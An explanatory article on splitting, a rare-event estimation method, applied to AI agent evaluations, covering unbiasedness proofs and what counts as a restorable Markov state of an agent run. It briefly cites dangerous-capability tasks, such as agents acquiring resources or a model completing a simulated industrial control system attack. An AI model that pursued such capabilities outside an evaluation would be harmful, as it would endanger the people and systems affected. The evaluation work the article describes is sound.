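# The Markov state requirement for cloning and restarting AI agent runs

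## How splitting estimates a success rate too small to observe directly

Splitting estimates the probability of an event so rare that ordinary repetition seldom produces it. The method copies the attempts that make progress towards the event, continues each copy independently, and gives every copy a reduced weight in the final count so that the copying does not inflate the estimate. According to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021), Kahn and Harris published the method in 1951 for particles crossing a nuclear shield and credited the idea to von Neumann. Telecommunications engineers later used it to estimate packet losses.

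AI agents are a newer candidate for splitting. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it act on a computer, and a run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to finish. The statistics carry over fairly easily, but copying a run is harder. Proofs that splitting gives the right answer on average assume that every copy restarts from the state the original run had reached. A state is a description complete enough that knowing the earlier history would not change the odds of what follows. Mathematicians call a process with such a description a Markov process, so this assumption is called the Markov state requirement.

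### Why evaluators want so small a number

Developers and outside evaluators test agents on dangerous tasks before release. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers also have to assess the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

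On the hardest of these tasks, the agent nearly always fails. If an agent completes a task with probability p = 0.0023, or about once in 435 runs, ten runs will all fail about 98% of the time, which is the same result an agent with no ability would produce. But someone who runs that agent 1,000 times independently has a 90% chance of at least one success. Wide deployment makes this problem worse. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a one-in-a-billion failure can still occur many times if a billion people run agents continuously. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, similarly criticize standard evaluations because a model can behave safely in a small test and then reveal dangerous information over billions of requests.

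A measured success rate of zero can also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. If one of those earlier models had a success rate of one in a thousand, ten attempts would almost certainly all have failed.

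Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out an upper bound on an agent's chance of completing a task when it has failed every test. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent fails all ten tests at each of them. Under their assumptions, an evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%, provided it gets no more than 169 tries at individual milestones and every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the 1% bound holds for at most 10 tries. An evaluator who wants the probability itself, rather than an upper bound, has to estimate it.

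Direct sampling, the obvious way to estimate a success rate p, starts N runs from the beginning and divides the number of successes by N. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) treats agent evaluation as this kind of sampling problem and notes that the expected number of runs per success is 1/p. A single success is too few for a precise estimate. The usual measure of precision is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the true value. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) puts it at about $1/\sqrt{Np}$ for direct sampling. With p = 0.0023, a thousand runs yield 2.3 successes on average and a relative error of 66%, and one time in ten they yield no successes. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 43,000 runs, or ten times as many if the event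 is ten times rarer.

### What happens during a run

To copy a run partway through, an evaluator has to know what the run consists of. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness, which is the software that prompts the model and carries out its requests, assembles the context, which is the exact sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text) that the model reads before its next action. At the start, the context holds the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the task. The model then generates new tokens that form either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times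 before the model stops.

An agent's tool calls can change its environment, meaning everything the agent acts on. A command may write a file, start a program or change a record in a remote database. The observation that comes back depends on the environment as earlier actions have left it. So the context grows and the environment changes during a run, and the next action depends on both.

An agent's runs vary because the software draws each token at random, using probabilities that the model computes. The environment can also add randomness, for instance when a server responds slowly. Two runs with the same start can therefore diverge within the first sentence, and p is the share of all possible runs from that start that succeed.

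### Fixed splitting, step by step

The evaluator learns little from most failed runs, because they fail early and in ordinary ways. Splitting shifts effort to the runs that made progress. The simplest version, fixed splitting, works as follows.

1. Choose one or more levels, stages of progress that a run can reach on the way to success. In a simulated network attack, a level might be the moment the agent first logs in to a second machine. Choose also a copying factor R for each level. Both choices come before any run starts.
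2. Start N runs from the beginning and let each continue until it reaches the first level or ends.
3. When a run first reaches a level, save its state at that moment, the entry state, and continue from it R times, with fresh randomness each time. Each continuation is a clone. (The original may serve as one of the R, or stop there, so long as exactly R continuations go forward.)
4. Treat the clones in the same way at the next level, and so on until every one has succeeded or failed.
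5. Count the successes S and divide by N times all the copying factors:

$$\hat p = \frac{S}{N\,R_1 R_2 \cdots R_k}$$

The denominator is larger than the number of runs actually started. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues interpret it as the number of paths that could have started if every run had reached every level. Another way to calculate the estimate is to use weights, as Kahn and Harris did. They split a particle in two at each boundary and gave each of the two half the original's weight. Similarly, each of 50 clones carries a fiftieth of its parent's weight, so if the parent had a weight of 1, a clone that succeeds counts as a fiftieth of a success.

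Here is the earlier agent again, with one level in the middle of its task. Of N = 1,000 runs, 2% reach the level, which gives 20 entry states. From those states the average chance of going on to complete the task is 0.115. The overall probability is then 0.02 × 0.115 = 0.0023. Direct sampling would show the evaluator about 2.3 successes. With R = 50, the 20 entry states become 1,000 clones, and about 115 of them succeed. The estimate is

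$$\hat p = \frac{115}{1{,}000 \times 50} = 0.0023$$

This is the same number, but based on 115 observed successes instead of two or three. It is also unbiased, meaning correct on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, provided each clone started from its parent's entry state.

The 115 successes came from only 20 parents, so the relative error of the estimate is larger than the roughly 9% that 1,000 independent trials would give. The number of parents varies by chance, and another thousand runs might well have produced 14 or 27. Even if every entry state had the same 0.115 chance of success, the relative error would be 24%, and unlimited copying would reduce it only to 22%.

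Entry states usually also differ in h(x), the probability that a run now in state x goes on to complete the task. Suppose that h(x) is 0.46 in a quarter of entry states and zero in the rest, perhaps because the agent has already broken something it will need later. The average is still 0.115 and p is still 0.0023, but now about five parents account for all the successes, and the relative error rises to 45%. Using the second thousand attempts for fresh runs from the beginning would have given a relative error of 47%, so splitting has almost no benefit here beyond the saving from shorter continuations. Reducing the error substantially requires starting more runs, because more clones of the same 20 parents will not help much.

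The large gains from splitting come with rarer events and more levels. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider an idealised event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, reached through 20 levels, where one path in ten passes each level. With 1,000 simulated paths at each level, the relative error is about 42%. A thousand direct attempts would almost certainly never produce the event. They call the setting unrealistic because it ignores the dependence between stages, but it gives the order of magnitude of the gain.

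The copying factor needs some care when there are many levels. Too much copying makes the number of runs grow out of control, and too little lets the runs die out, so Glasserman and colleagues recommend a factor at which about one clone per parent reaches the next level. With a single level, the exact factor matters little. A related version, fixed effort, sets the number of continuations at each level in advance. Adaptive versions choose the levels from the runs themselves, and one of them underlies the estimator in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

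Evaluators must also choose the levels. Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method, a much newer method related to splitting that estimates the chance of passing each stage separately and multiplies the results. When they counted a run as successful only if it had passed every milestone in order, the method did well on all but one task. When they judged runs by the final answer alone, the milestone estimates were too low, and for seven of ten tasks the true rate lay outside the confidence interval. Some runs had reached the right answer without passing the chosen milestones. Splitting would also miss those runs if it required a run to reach each level before it could succeed. Evaluators can fix this by counting any run that completes the task as having reached every level, so that it enters the total at full weight.

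The milestone method can also start the agent from a human-written solution to the earlier stages. This is convenient, but a tidy human solution may leave the agent better or worse placed than its own work would have. Splitting's main attraction for agents is that it starts clones only from states the agent's own runs reached, including any mess they made along the way. This is also why splitting depends so heavily on copying those states accurately.

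### Where the state of a run is kept

Saving an entry state is nearly trivial in the fields where splitting was developed. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, López and Azarbahram (2026) require that a simulator can pause and resume from its current state, and that each resumed copy can continue with fresh randomness, independent of the others. They call these conditions mild and find that the vast majority of simulators for communication networks satisfy them. In a worked example from López (2026), *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, the whole state of the network consists of four numbers: the backlog of work, the service capacity, the level of stress, and a counter for how long the delay has stayed above a limit. The program clones the network by saving these numbers and loading them fifty times.

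Failure in that example means a delay that lasts too long, so the present delay alone does not determine the odds of what follows. López therefore had to add a piece of the history, the counter, to the state. He could do so because he wrote the simulator and knew what the future depended on.

Nobody is in that position with an AI agent. The model typically runs on a provider's servers, the harness runs somewhere else, and the files and programs the agent works on are on a third machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that deliberately separates the event log, the harness and the sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent's commands execute), so that each can fail and be replaced without the others. It stores some of the credentials for outside services elsewhere again. This design makes sense for keeping an agent running, but it means that each of the 20 entry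 states an evaluator needs to save is spread across several places instead of contained in one file.

An agent may also use services outside its machine that belong to other people. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the machine removes the report but not the changes to the database. The agent then has a changed database and no report, a combination that did not occur at that point in its original run.

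Some systems get clean copies by restricting what an agent may do. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for software agents, saves the disk and the matching context after every turn, but not the machine's memory. This is safe because the harness forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends. *Belayer* (2026), which recovers interrupted training runs, gives no guarantee for deployments where agents can write to remote services. Such limits are often acceptable in training. An evaluator can adopt them too, but the resulting p applies to the restricted agent, and the agent people worry about may be able to leave a server running in the background or send an email.

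*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a proposal for testing agents from intermediate points of long tasks, specifies four things to save at each starting point: the state of the environment, the history visible to the agent, the information already revealed to it, and its remaining budget. The budget is easy to forget, and a clone that restarts with a full allowance of time may succeed where its parent would have run out. Dividing by 1,000 × 50 works the same way in either case, and the resulting estimate doesn't show whether the clones were faithful. What exactly has to be copied before a clone's success can count as a fiftieth of its parent's?

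## Why the estimate is unbiased and where the proof needs the exact state

A clone's success can count as a fiftieth of its parent's if the clone starts with the same chance of success that the parent had when it was copied. The proof that splitting gives an unbiased estimate is mostly bookkeeping around that condition. It is short enough to give in full, and it shows which step fails when a restore (any procedure that produces a starting point for a clone) loses part of the state.

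### The proof for one level

Take fixed splitting with a single level that every successful run has to pass. Let q be the probability that a run reaches the level, and let X be its entry state, which differs from run to run. Of N runs, Nq reach the level on average. Each of them gets R clones. A clone that starts from entry state x succeeds with probability h(x), so the R clones of that parent produce R·h(x) successes on average. Write E[h(X)] for the average of h over the entry states of runs that reach the level. The expected number of successes is then N·q·R·E[h(X)], and dividing by NR gives the expected value of the estimate:

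$$E[\hat p] = \frac{N\,q\,R\,E[h(X)]}{N\,R} = q\,E[h(X)]$$

The other half of the proof concerns ordinary runs, without copying. A run succeeds if it reaches the level, which happens with probability q, and then completes the task. If it entered the level in state x, it completes the task with probability h(x), whatever it did before. Averaging over entry states gives p = q·E[h(X)], the same expression as in the first half.

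The proof uses the Markov property in the words "whatever it did before". Suppose an evaluator treats the files on the agent's machine as the whole state, and half of the runs that reach the level have read a password that now exists only in their context. Runs with identical files then have different chances of success, say 0.2 with the password and 0.03 without it, which average to the running example's 0.115. Clones rebuilt from the files all lack the password, so they succeed 3% of the time and the estimate averages 0.0006, about a quarter of the true 0.0023. Making more clones would reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias.

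The proof doesn't require the clones to be independent. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are related, so clones that share random numbers make the estimate noisier without shifting its average.

### Several levels

With several levels, p is the product of the chances of passing each stage, and the fraction of clones that pass a stage estimates that stage's chance. This isn't enough to show that the product of the fractions is an unbiased estimate of p, because the average of a product can be relied on to equal the product of the averages only when the factors are unrelated. Here they are related, since an unusually good batch of entry states at the first level sends more clones to the second, and those clones may also be better placed for the third.

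The proof in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) avoids this problem by tracking counts instead of fractions. Let γₙ(x) be the probability that an ordinary run reaches level n and enters it in state x. The claim is that the expected number of arrivals at level n in state x is γₙ(x) times N times the product of the copying factors used so far.

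At the first level this is obvious, since N runs produce N·γ₁(x) arrivals in state x on average. Now suppose it holds at level n. Each arrival in state x becomes Rₙ clones, and each clone goes on to enter the next level in state y with some probability P(x, y). The expected number of arrivals in y is therefore

$$R_n \sum_x N R_1 \cdots R_{n-1}\,\gamma_n(x)\,P(x,y) = N R_1 \cdots R_n\,\gamma_{n+1}(y)$$

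The equality holds because an ordinary run also reaches y by first entering level n in some state x and then moving to y with probability P(x, y). The proof uses the Markov property again here, once per level. With success treated as the last level, dividing the expected number of successes by N and all the copying factors gives p.

Using several levels also places a stricter requirement on the restore. A clone must have the right probability of success, which is all that a single level requires, and it must also reach the next level with the right distribution over states, because the next round of copying starts from there.

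Hodgson and colleagues give a proof that works backward from the last level to the first. They credit the argument to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who found and fixed a problem in an earlier proof by Garvels. The same argument covers fixed-effort splitting when the evaluator draws the starting points at random, with replacement, from the runs that reached the level.

### What the proof takes for granted

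The proof relies on four conditions, and an evaluator can break any one of them while respecting the rest.

- Clones start from states that the agent itself reached, in the proportions in which it reached them.
- The restore is faithful, so a clone of a run in state x succeeds with probability h(x).
- The rules after the restore are those of an ordinary run, with the same model, instructions, tools and limits.
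- The moment of copying is a stopping time, which means that the history of the run up to that moment settles whether the moment has come.

The proportions of entry states can be wrong unintentionally. If the snapshot software tends to crash on machines running many programs, and the evaluator drops those runs, the remaining entry states are a skewed sample. The dropped runs may be the ones in which the agent was doing something elaborate.

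Faithful restoring is one line in López's algorithm for communication networks: on reaching a level, store a checkpoint with all the simulator state required for restarting. With agents, most of the difficulty is in carrying out that step.

An evaluator may change the rules after a restore only if they correct for the change exactly. Højmark and colleagues tested a method that gets this correction wrong. In expert best-of-N, the model generates several possible next messages, the software ranks them by their probability under the model, and a human expert picks the first one that looks like progress. If the expert picks the message ranked i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)). The correct factor is the message's probability under the agent's normal behaviour divided by its probability under the expert's selection. When nearly any message would do, that ratio is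 close to 1, but the method's factor is at most one half, even if the expert always takes the first suggestion. On a trivial task with eight milestones, in which the agent had to keep doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96% of ordinary runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is about what multiplying by one half eight times gives.

### Why the moment of copying must not depend on the future

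Runs reach a level at different times. One agent logs in to the second machine after 12 tool calls and another after 40. The ordinary Markov property applies at a fixed step. For example, given the state after step 12, the earlier history gives no further information about what happens next. The proof needs this to hold at the step when a run enters the level, which is random. This stronger condition is called the strong Markov property.

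For a process that moves in discrete steps, the strong Markov property follows from the ordinary one. We can group the runs by the step t at which they entered the level. Whether a run belongs to group t depends only on its first t steps, so the ordinary property applies to that group at step t, and summing over the groups gives the strong property. An agent's run is a sequence of discrete steps (tokens and tool calls), so an evaluator who has captured a true state needs no further assumption to get the strong property.

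The sorting argument fails when membership of a group depends on what comes later. For example, if we toss a fair coin repeatedly and pick out the moment just before the first head, the next toss is certain to be a head, even though the coin has no memory. Stopping times avoid this problem because they can be identified from the run so far. "The agent's first login" and "the fiftieth tool call" are stopping times, but "ten steps before the agent succeeded" and "the last time it was on the right track" are not.

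An evaluator could make this mistake for quite innocent reasons, such as keeping snapshots only from successful runs to save disk space. Suppose that a level has two equally common entry states, with success chances of 0.2 and 0.02. The average is 0.11. Runs from the better state are ten times as likely to succeed, so among the runs that later succeeded, ten out of eleven passed through it. Clones started only from those runs' entry states succeed at an average rate of

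$$\frac{E[h^2]}{E[h]} = \frac{(0.2^2 + 0.02^2)/2}{0.11} = 0.184$$

This is 67% too high, even though every snapshot is perfect and every clone follows the normal rules. The ratio exceeds E[h] by the variance of h divided by its mean, so the estimate is always too high unless all entry states are equally likely to lead to success. In the less favourable version of the running example, where only a quarter of entry states can lead to success, every surviving snapshot comes from that quarter and the estimate is four times too high. Restarting only from runs that failed makes the estimate too low, though by less. With the two states above, it gives 0.101 instead of 0.11.

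The safe procedure is to save the entry state when a run reaches the level, before anyone knows how the run will end, and then copy every saved state or a random sample of them. Otherwise, people are likely to pick starting points from successful transcripts, since those are the ones they tend to keep and study.

### Adaptive splitting

Adaptive splitting, which chooses its levels as it goes, seems at first to break this rule. It starts n runs and lets them all finish. An importance function scores how close each state is to success, and a run's best score is the highest it reaches. The algorithm sets the level at the k-th lowest best score and discards every run that never exceeded it. It replaces each discarded run by picking a surviving run at random, copying it at the first moment its score exceeded the level, and continuing the copy with fresh randomness. It then multiplies the weights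 by the share of runs that survived, and repeats the process until the runs reach the target.

When the algorithm copies a survivor, it already has a record of how that run ended. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the algorithm selects survivors only on whether they passed the level, which was already true at the point in the run that it copies. If it favoured survivors that later went furthest, it would repeat the mistake of the evaluator who kept only successful snapshots.

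In an early proof, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014, *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*) showed that the estimate is unbiased for any k if the algorithm can sample exactly what happens beyond a level. They call this assumption generally unrealistic, but note that continuing a one-dimensional process from the level gives an exact sample if the process has the strong Markov property. Where no such continuation is available, practitioners use approximate sampling, which introduces a bias that shrinks only as the sampler runs longer.

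The idealisation is unnecessary. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) proved that for Markov chains the estimate is unbiased whatever the importance function and the number of runs. Scoring an agent's progress badly therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The proof requires the randomness in each continuation to be independent of everything drawn before, and each level to be a kind of stopping time, determined by what the runs did up to that level.

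The theorem also allows unequal copying. An evaluator may make 100 clones of a promising entry state and 10 of a less promising one, provided that each clone's weight is its parent's weight divided by the expected number of copies. The evaluator may also drop some states at random, as long as every state has some chance of being kept and the survivors' weights are increased to compensate.

Small departures from the procedure can bias the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle drifting away from its target and compared the correct algorithm with two incorrect versions, averaging six million repetitions of each. The versions differed only in how they handled ties, when several runs have the same best score. In the easier case, the correct algorithm reproduced the true probability of 0.00036 for every number of runs they tried. A version that always replaced exactly one run, even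 when several were tied for last place, gave about half that value. In a harder case, with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same version's estimate was more than 80 times too low. Ties are rare in finely resolved physical simulations, and the bias shrinks with the time step. But an agent's progress through four or five milestones takes only a few values, so ties would occur in nearly every round.

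Unbiasedness also guarantees only that the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, and an evaluator will probably run the procedure once. In another experiment, Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that could reach its target by two routes. With a poor importance function, the largest 1,000 of six million estimates accounted for about nine-tenths of the overall mean. Nearly every estimate was far too low, and a few enormous ones made up the difference. With a better function, removing the top 1,000 lowered the mean by only about a quarter. They suggest comparing the results from several importance functions, which should all agree given enough repetitions.

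The adaptive estimator in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* works on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), not full agent runs. It produced fewer zero estimates than the baselines.

### When the simulator only approximates the process

The guarantee can also fail even when no data is lost. Many physical processes move continuously, but a computer usually simulates them in small time steps and checks at each step whether the path has crossed a level. Hodgson and colleagues explain that this introduces a bias because the simulated positions don't have quite the right distribution, and because even with perfect positions the path could cross a level and come back between two checks.

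Splitting is still unbiased here, but it estimates the success rate of the step-by-step approximation instead of the intended process. The same applies to agents. If restoring a run changes how it behaves, splitting estimates the success rate of a process that behaves normally before the level and differently after it, which no agent in actual use does.

Hodgson and colleagues remove the error by enclosing the path in a chain of small regions and shrinking any region that leaves it unclear whether a crossing occurred. In a one-dimensional test, the exact method took 19 seconds per estimate, less time than the finer approximations took. In two dimensions, it took 534 minutes, while the slowest approximation took less than two minutes.

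Agents are easier in this respect because their runs already consist of discrete steps. An evaluator may still notice a crossing late, for example when the agent logs in halfway through a long command and the harness detects the login only when the command returns. Hodgson and colleagues prove that copying somewhat later than the crossing leaves the estimate unbiased. They treat the copies as identical until the later moment and independent from then on, so the delay only adds some variance. The evaluator can therefore wait for the command to finish, as long as the clones start from the state at that point and not from a reconstruction of the earlier one.

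### The nearest test on agents

Højmark and colleagues came closest to testing these ideas directly on agents, in an experiment on the milestone method that Phuong and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now well out of date, but the comparison between methods is still informative. The ten tasks involved running Python code, using a terminal and solving logic problems, and each had two to eight milestones. The researchers made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

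Each attempt at a later milestone started from a randomly chosen attempt that had passed the previous one. This version of the method is therefore a form of fixed-effort splitting, with milestones as levels, and the proof of unbiasedness applies to it if the conditions hold. The selection also uses no hindsight, because an attempt only had to pass the previous milestone to qualify as a starting point, and the agent's submitted answer determined immediately whether it had passed.

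They graded the full runs both strictly, with every milestone required, and by the final answer alone. Five of the ten tasks show how far the results diverged:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
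| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |

In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 full runs found the right final answer without submitting every milestone correctly and in order, as did 33 full runs of freon volume. Only the grading changed between the last two columns, so the difference between them must come from the bypassed milestones and not from a faulty restart.

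Only the strict grading tests the restarts, and the method did well on it. Eight of the ten estimates were below the observed rate, but the average shortfall over all ten tasks was only 1.7 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with samples of this size. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for splitting in general. The tasks were short, most of the success rates were between 20% and 96%, and a bias of a few points would have gone unnoticed. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a bias of that size could be much larger than the rate itself.

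Højmark and colleagues also changed where each milestone starts. In the original method, Phuong and colleagues started each one from a human-written "golden" solution to the earlier stages. The change matters for the proof because, when runs start from a golden state g, the estimate converges to q·h(g) instead of q·E[h(X)]. The two need not be equal, and more samples from g cannot show which is larger.

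The problem affects published safety results. On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound on the success rate of less than one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-examined the task and caution that prepared states may not represent the states an agent reaches by itself. The reported bound therefore covers an agent that a human has set up afresh at every stage, and extending it to an agent working alone requires a further assumption.

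Starting from the agent's own attempts removes that assumption, but the evaluator must still decide what to save from each attempt. According to their appendix, Højmark and colleagues saved the text of the run and the number of messages the agent had left. That is plainly enough for the number-doubling task. But in the agent-script task, the agent had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output, so its chance of success also depended on a file. The listed steps don't mention copying files. This was also the only task that fell outside its interval under strict grading, with an estimate a tenth of the observed rate.

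The data can't show that the restart caused the gap between the estimate and the observed rate of 1%. That rate is a single success in 100 runs, and an agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the top of the estimate's interval, would succeed at least once in 100 runs about 26% of the time. The interval is probably also too narrow, because its formula treats attempts at a milestone as independent when many of them shared a parent. To find out whether the saved text was enough, someone would have to work out what else the agent's next steps depended on.

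## What makes a description of a run a state

The text that Højmark and colleagues saved from each attempt was enough to restart it if that text amounted to a state. A state makes the earlier history irrelevant to the odds of what follows. Formally, write D for the description of a run at step t and F for any event after step t. Then D is a state if

$$P(F \mid D, \text{ steps before } t) = P(F \mid D) \quad \text{for every } F$$

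Two runs can fit the same description but have reached that point in different ways. If some later event is more likely in one run than in the other, the description is incomplete.

A state can leave out anything that won't affect the rest of the run, such as a log file that nothing will ever read. What it must include depends on the rules of the run. In *SPROUT*, the disk and the context together form a state only because the harness forbids background processes.

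### Observations, transcripts and beliefs

A small example helps to distinguish a state from several things that resemble it. A program on the agent's machine protects a file with a code from 1 to 10. It draws the code at random at the start of each run and allows eight guesses. After each guess, it replies only with "right" or "wrong" and the number of guesses left. The agent has guessed five different numbers, all wrong, and has three guesses left. The evaluator has set a level at this point and wants to copy the run.

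The latest observation, "wrong, three guesses left", is not a state, because a careless agent that had guessed 1 five times would have received the same reply. The careful agent will find the code with probability 3/5. The careless one still has nine candidates, so even if it repeats no more guesses, its chance is 1/3.

The transcript lists all five guesses, which is enough to determine the odds in this example. But a transcript is a saved record, and it may differ from what the model reads. If the harness has trimmed the early guesses from the context, the agent may well try one of those numbers again, which a reader of the transcript wouldn't expect. The full history is everything the agent did and received, in order, whether or not anyone saved it.

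*ChronosPerseus* (2022), a paper on planning under uncertainty, defines a belief as a probability distribution over unobserved facts, given the history, and notes that it contains all the information the agent needs from the past. After five wrong guesses, the belief assigns a probability of 1/5 to each remaining number. It leaves out parts of the history that don't matter, such as the order of the guesses. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls the whole history a complete information state and, citing Åström's work from 1965, includes the belief among the shorter summaries that can replace it. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) proves for its own class of models that the latest observation and the belief together form a Markov process, given the action.

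The most direct description consists of the actual code (which the agent doesn't know), the number of guesses left and the agent's context. A perfect copy of the machine and the context would preserve all three.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the environment's hidden state from the agent's "internal state", meaning the history of actions and observations. A claim that a system "saves the agent's state" could refer to either, so readers need to check which one it saves.

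### The environment and the context as a pair

For an agent, the natural state is a pair x = (e, c), where e is the state of the environment and c is the context. *SPROUT* describes coding agents in this form, with slightly different letters. Each turn goes as follows, where "∼" means "is drawn from":

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

$$(e_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = U(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

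Here π gives the probabilities for the model's next action a, and P gives the probabilities for the environment's next state and the observation o it returns. U is the harness's rule for updating the context. In the simplest case, it appends the action and the observation.

Nothing on the right-hand side of these rules refers to a turn before t. The odds of the next pair therefore depend only on the present pair, and repeating the argument for each later turn gives the odds of the whole future. This makes the pair a state, provided that e and c together include everything the rules use. For example, if the harness ends a run after 100 turns, either e or c has to include the turn count.

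The pair can be a state even when neither half is one. Suppose a file holds a single digit, 0 or 1, and the harness keeps only a single digit in the context. A separate coin flip sets each digit at the start. On each turn, the agent writes its digit into the file, the tool returns the digit that the file held before, and the harness replaces the digit in the context with the returned one. The two digits swap places every turn.

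If we know both digits, we know everything that will follow. But someone who watches only the file and sees a 1 has only an even chance of predicting the next digit. If they remember that the file held a 0 one turn earlier, they can be sure the next digit is 0. Since the past still helps them predict, the file alone isn't a state, and by the same argument neither is the context alone.

The copied disk and context must come from the same turn. If the file holds 0 and the context holds 1 on turn 4, they hold 1 and 0 on turn 5. An evaluator who combines the file from turn 4 with the context from turn 5 gets two zeros, which this run could never have reached. *SPROUT* avoids this by branching only between turns, where the saved disk and context match. A model can request several tool calls in one message. Halfway through them, it has already requested the rest, so there is no context from which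 it could continue. To copy a run at that point, an evaluator would have to add the outstanding calls to the state.

*Representations and Classifications of Stochastic Processes* suggests that random processes in nature are all Markovian and look otherwise only because our observations are incomplete. The swapping digits fit that view. However, *Non-Markovian Causality in the Social Sciences with Some Theorems on Transitivity* gives reason to doubt that any scientifically useful state exists for a person, because memory and feelings don't have a uniform enough structure to describe. An agent is probably an easier case, since most of what it remembers between turns is text and files, which software can copy.

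### Why not save the full history?

The full history of a run is always trivially a state, because it already includes everything the agent did and received. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) defines the environment's state as the list of past actions and observations, and uses a function that gives the probability of each possible next observation from that list and the next action.

The objection is formally correct, and the mathematics of splitting allows for it. Bréhier and colleagues prove their theorem for a framework wider than Markov chains. In this framework, a clone's continuation must follow the distribution of complete runs conditional on the information kept up to the level. That information can be the full history.

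However, they also point out the implicit assumption that one can sample from that conditional distribution. This is the hard part for an agent. The history of the guessing run implies that the next guess has a one in five chance of being right. But to find out whether it is right, the agent has to send it to a running program that holds a particular code. The history is a list of past commands, not a program that someone can start.

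Zainullina and colleagues had this problem with software agents. They had the history of every run but no reliable way to save and reload the container in which the agent worked, so they couldn't use search methods that return to an earlier point. Repeating the recorded commands in a new container was expensive and could produce a different result, because process timing, the current time and external systems vary. They settled for two methods that never go back. In one, the agent proposes several actions and the software executes only the one with the best predicted outcome. In the other, the software picks the most promising of several finished runs.

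An evaluator with a full history still needs a procedure for turning that history into a working machine. The history determines how often the procedure should produce each possible machine, which matters when an exact copy isn't available.

### A repair whose clock nobody recorded

Reliability engineering has a classic case of an incomplete state. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) uses splitting to estimate how often systems with repairable parts break down. In one example, a repair is equally likely to take any length of time between 8 and 24 units, which we can call hours.

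Suppose a repair began 20 hours ago and will finish within the next 4 hours, after 2 hours on average. If the saved description records only that the part is under repair, the clone starts the repair again and waits 16 hours on average. A second part fails at a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that it fails before the first part is repaired is about 0.00014 in the original run and 0.0011 in the clone, which is eight times the correct value. If the repair had begun only an hour ago, the same omission would hardly have mattered.

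If an unfinished repair is equally likely to finish in the next hour no matter how long it has lasted, then "under repair" is a complete description, and the time already spent on the repair can be left out. Repair times then follow an exponential distribution. Engineers call other cases non-Markovian because the list of working and broken parts is no longer a state.

The standard remedy is to add clocks to the state. Budde and colleagues give every failure and every repair a clock that starts at a random value and counts down. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as the system's current configuration together with the time left on each active timer. According to the paper, the configuration alone can be too little to judge how close the system is to failure. *Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic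 Markov processes* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2019) covers systems such as dams and nuclear plants, and includes in the state the time since an ageing component was last renewed.

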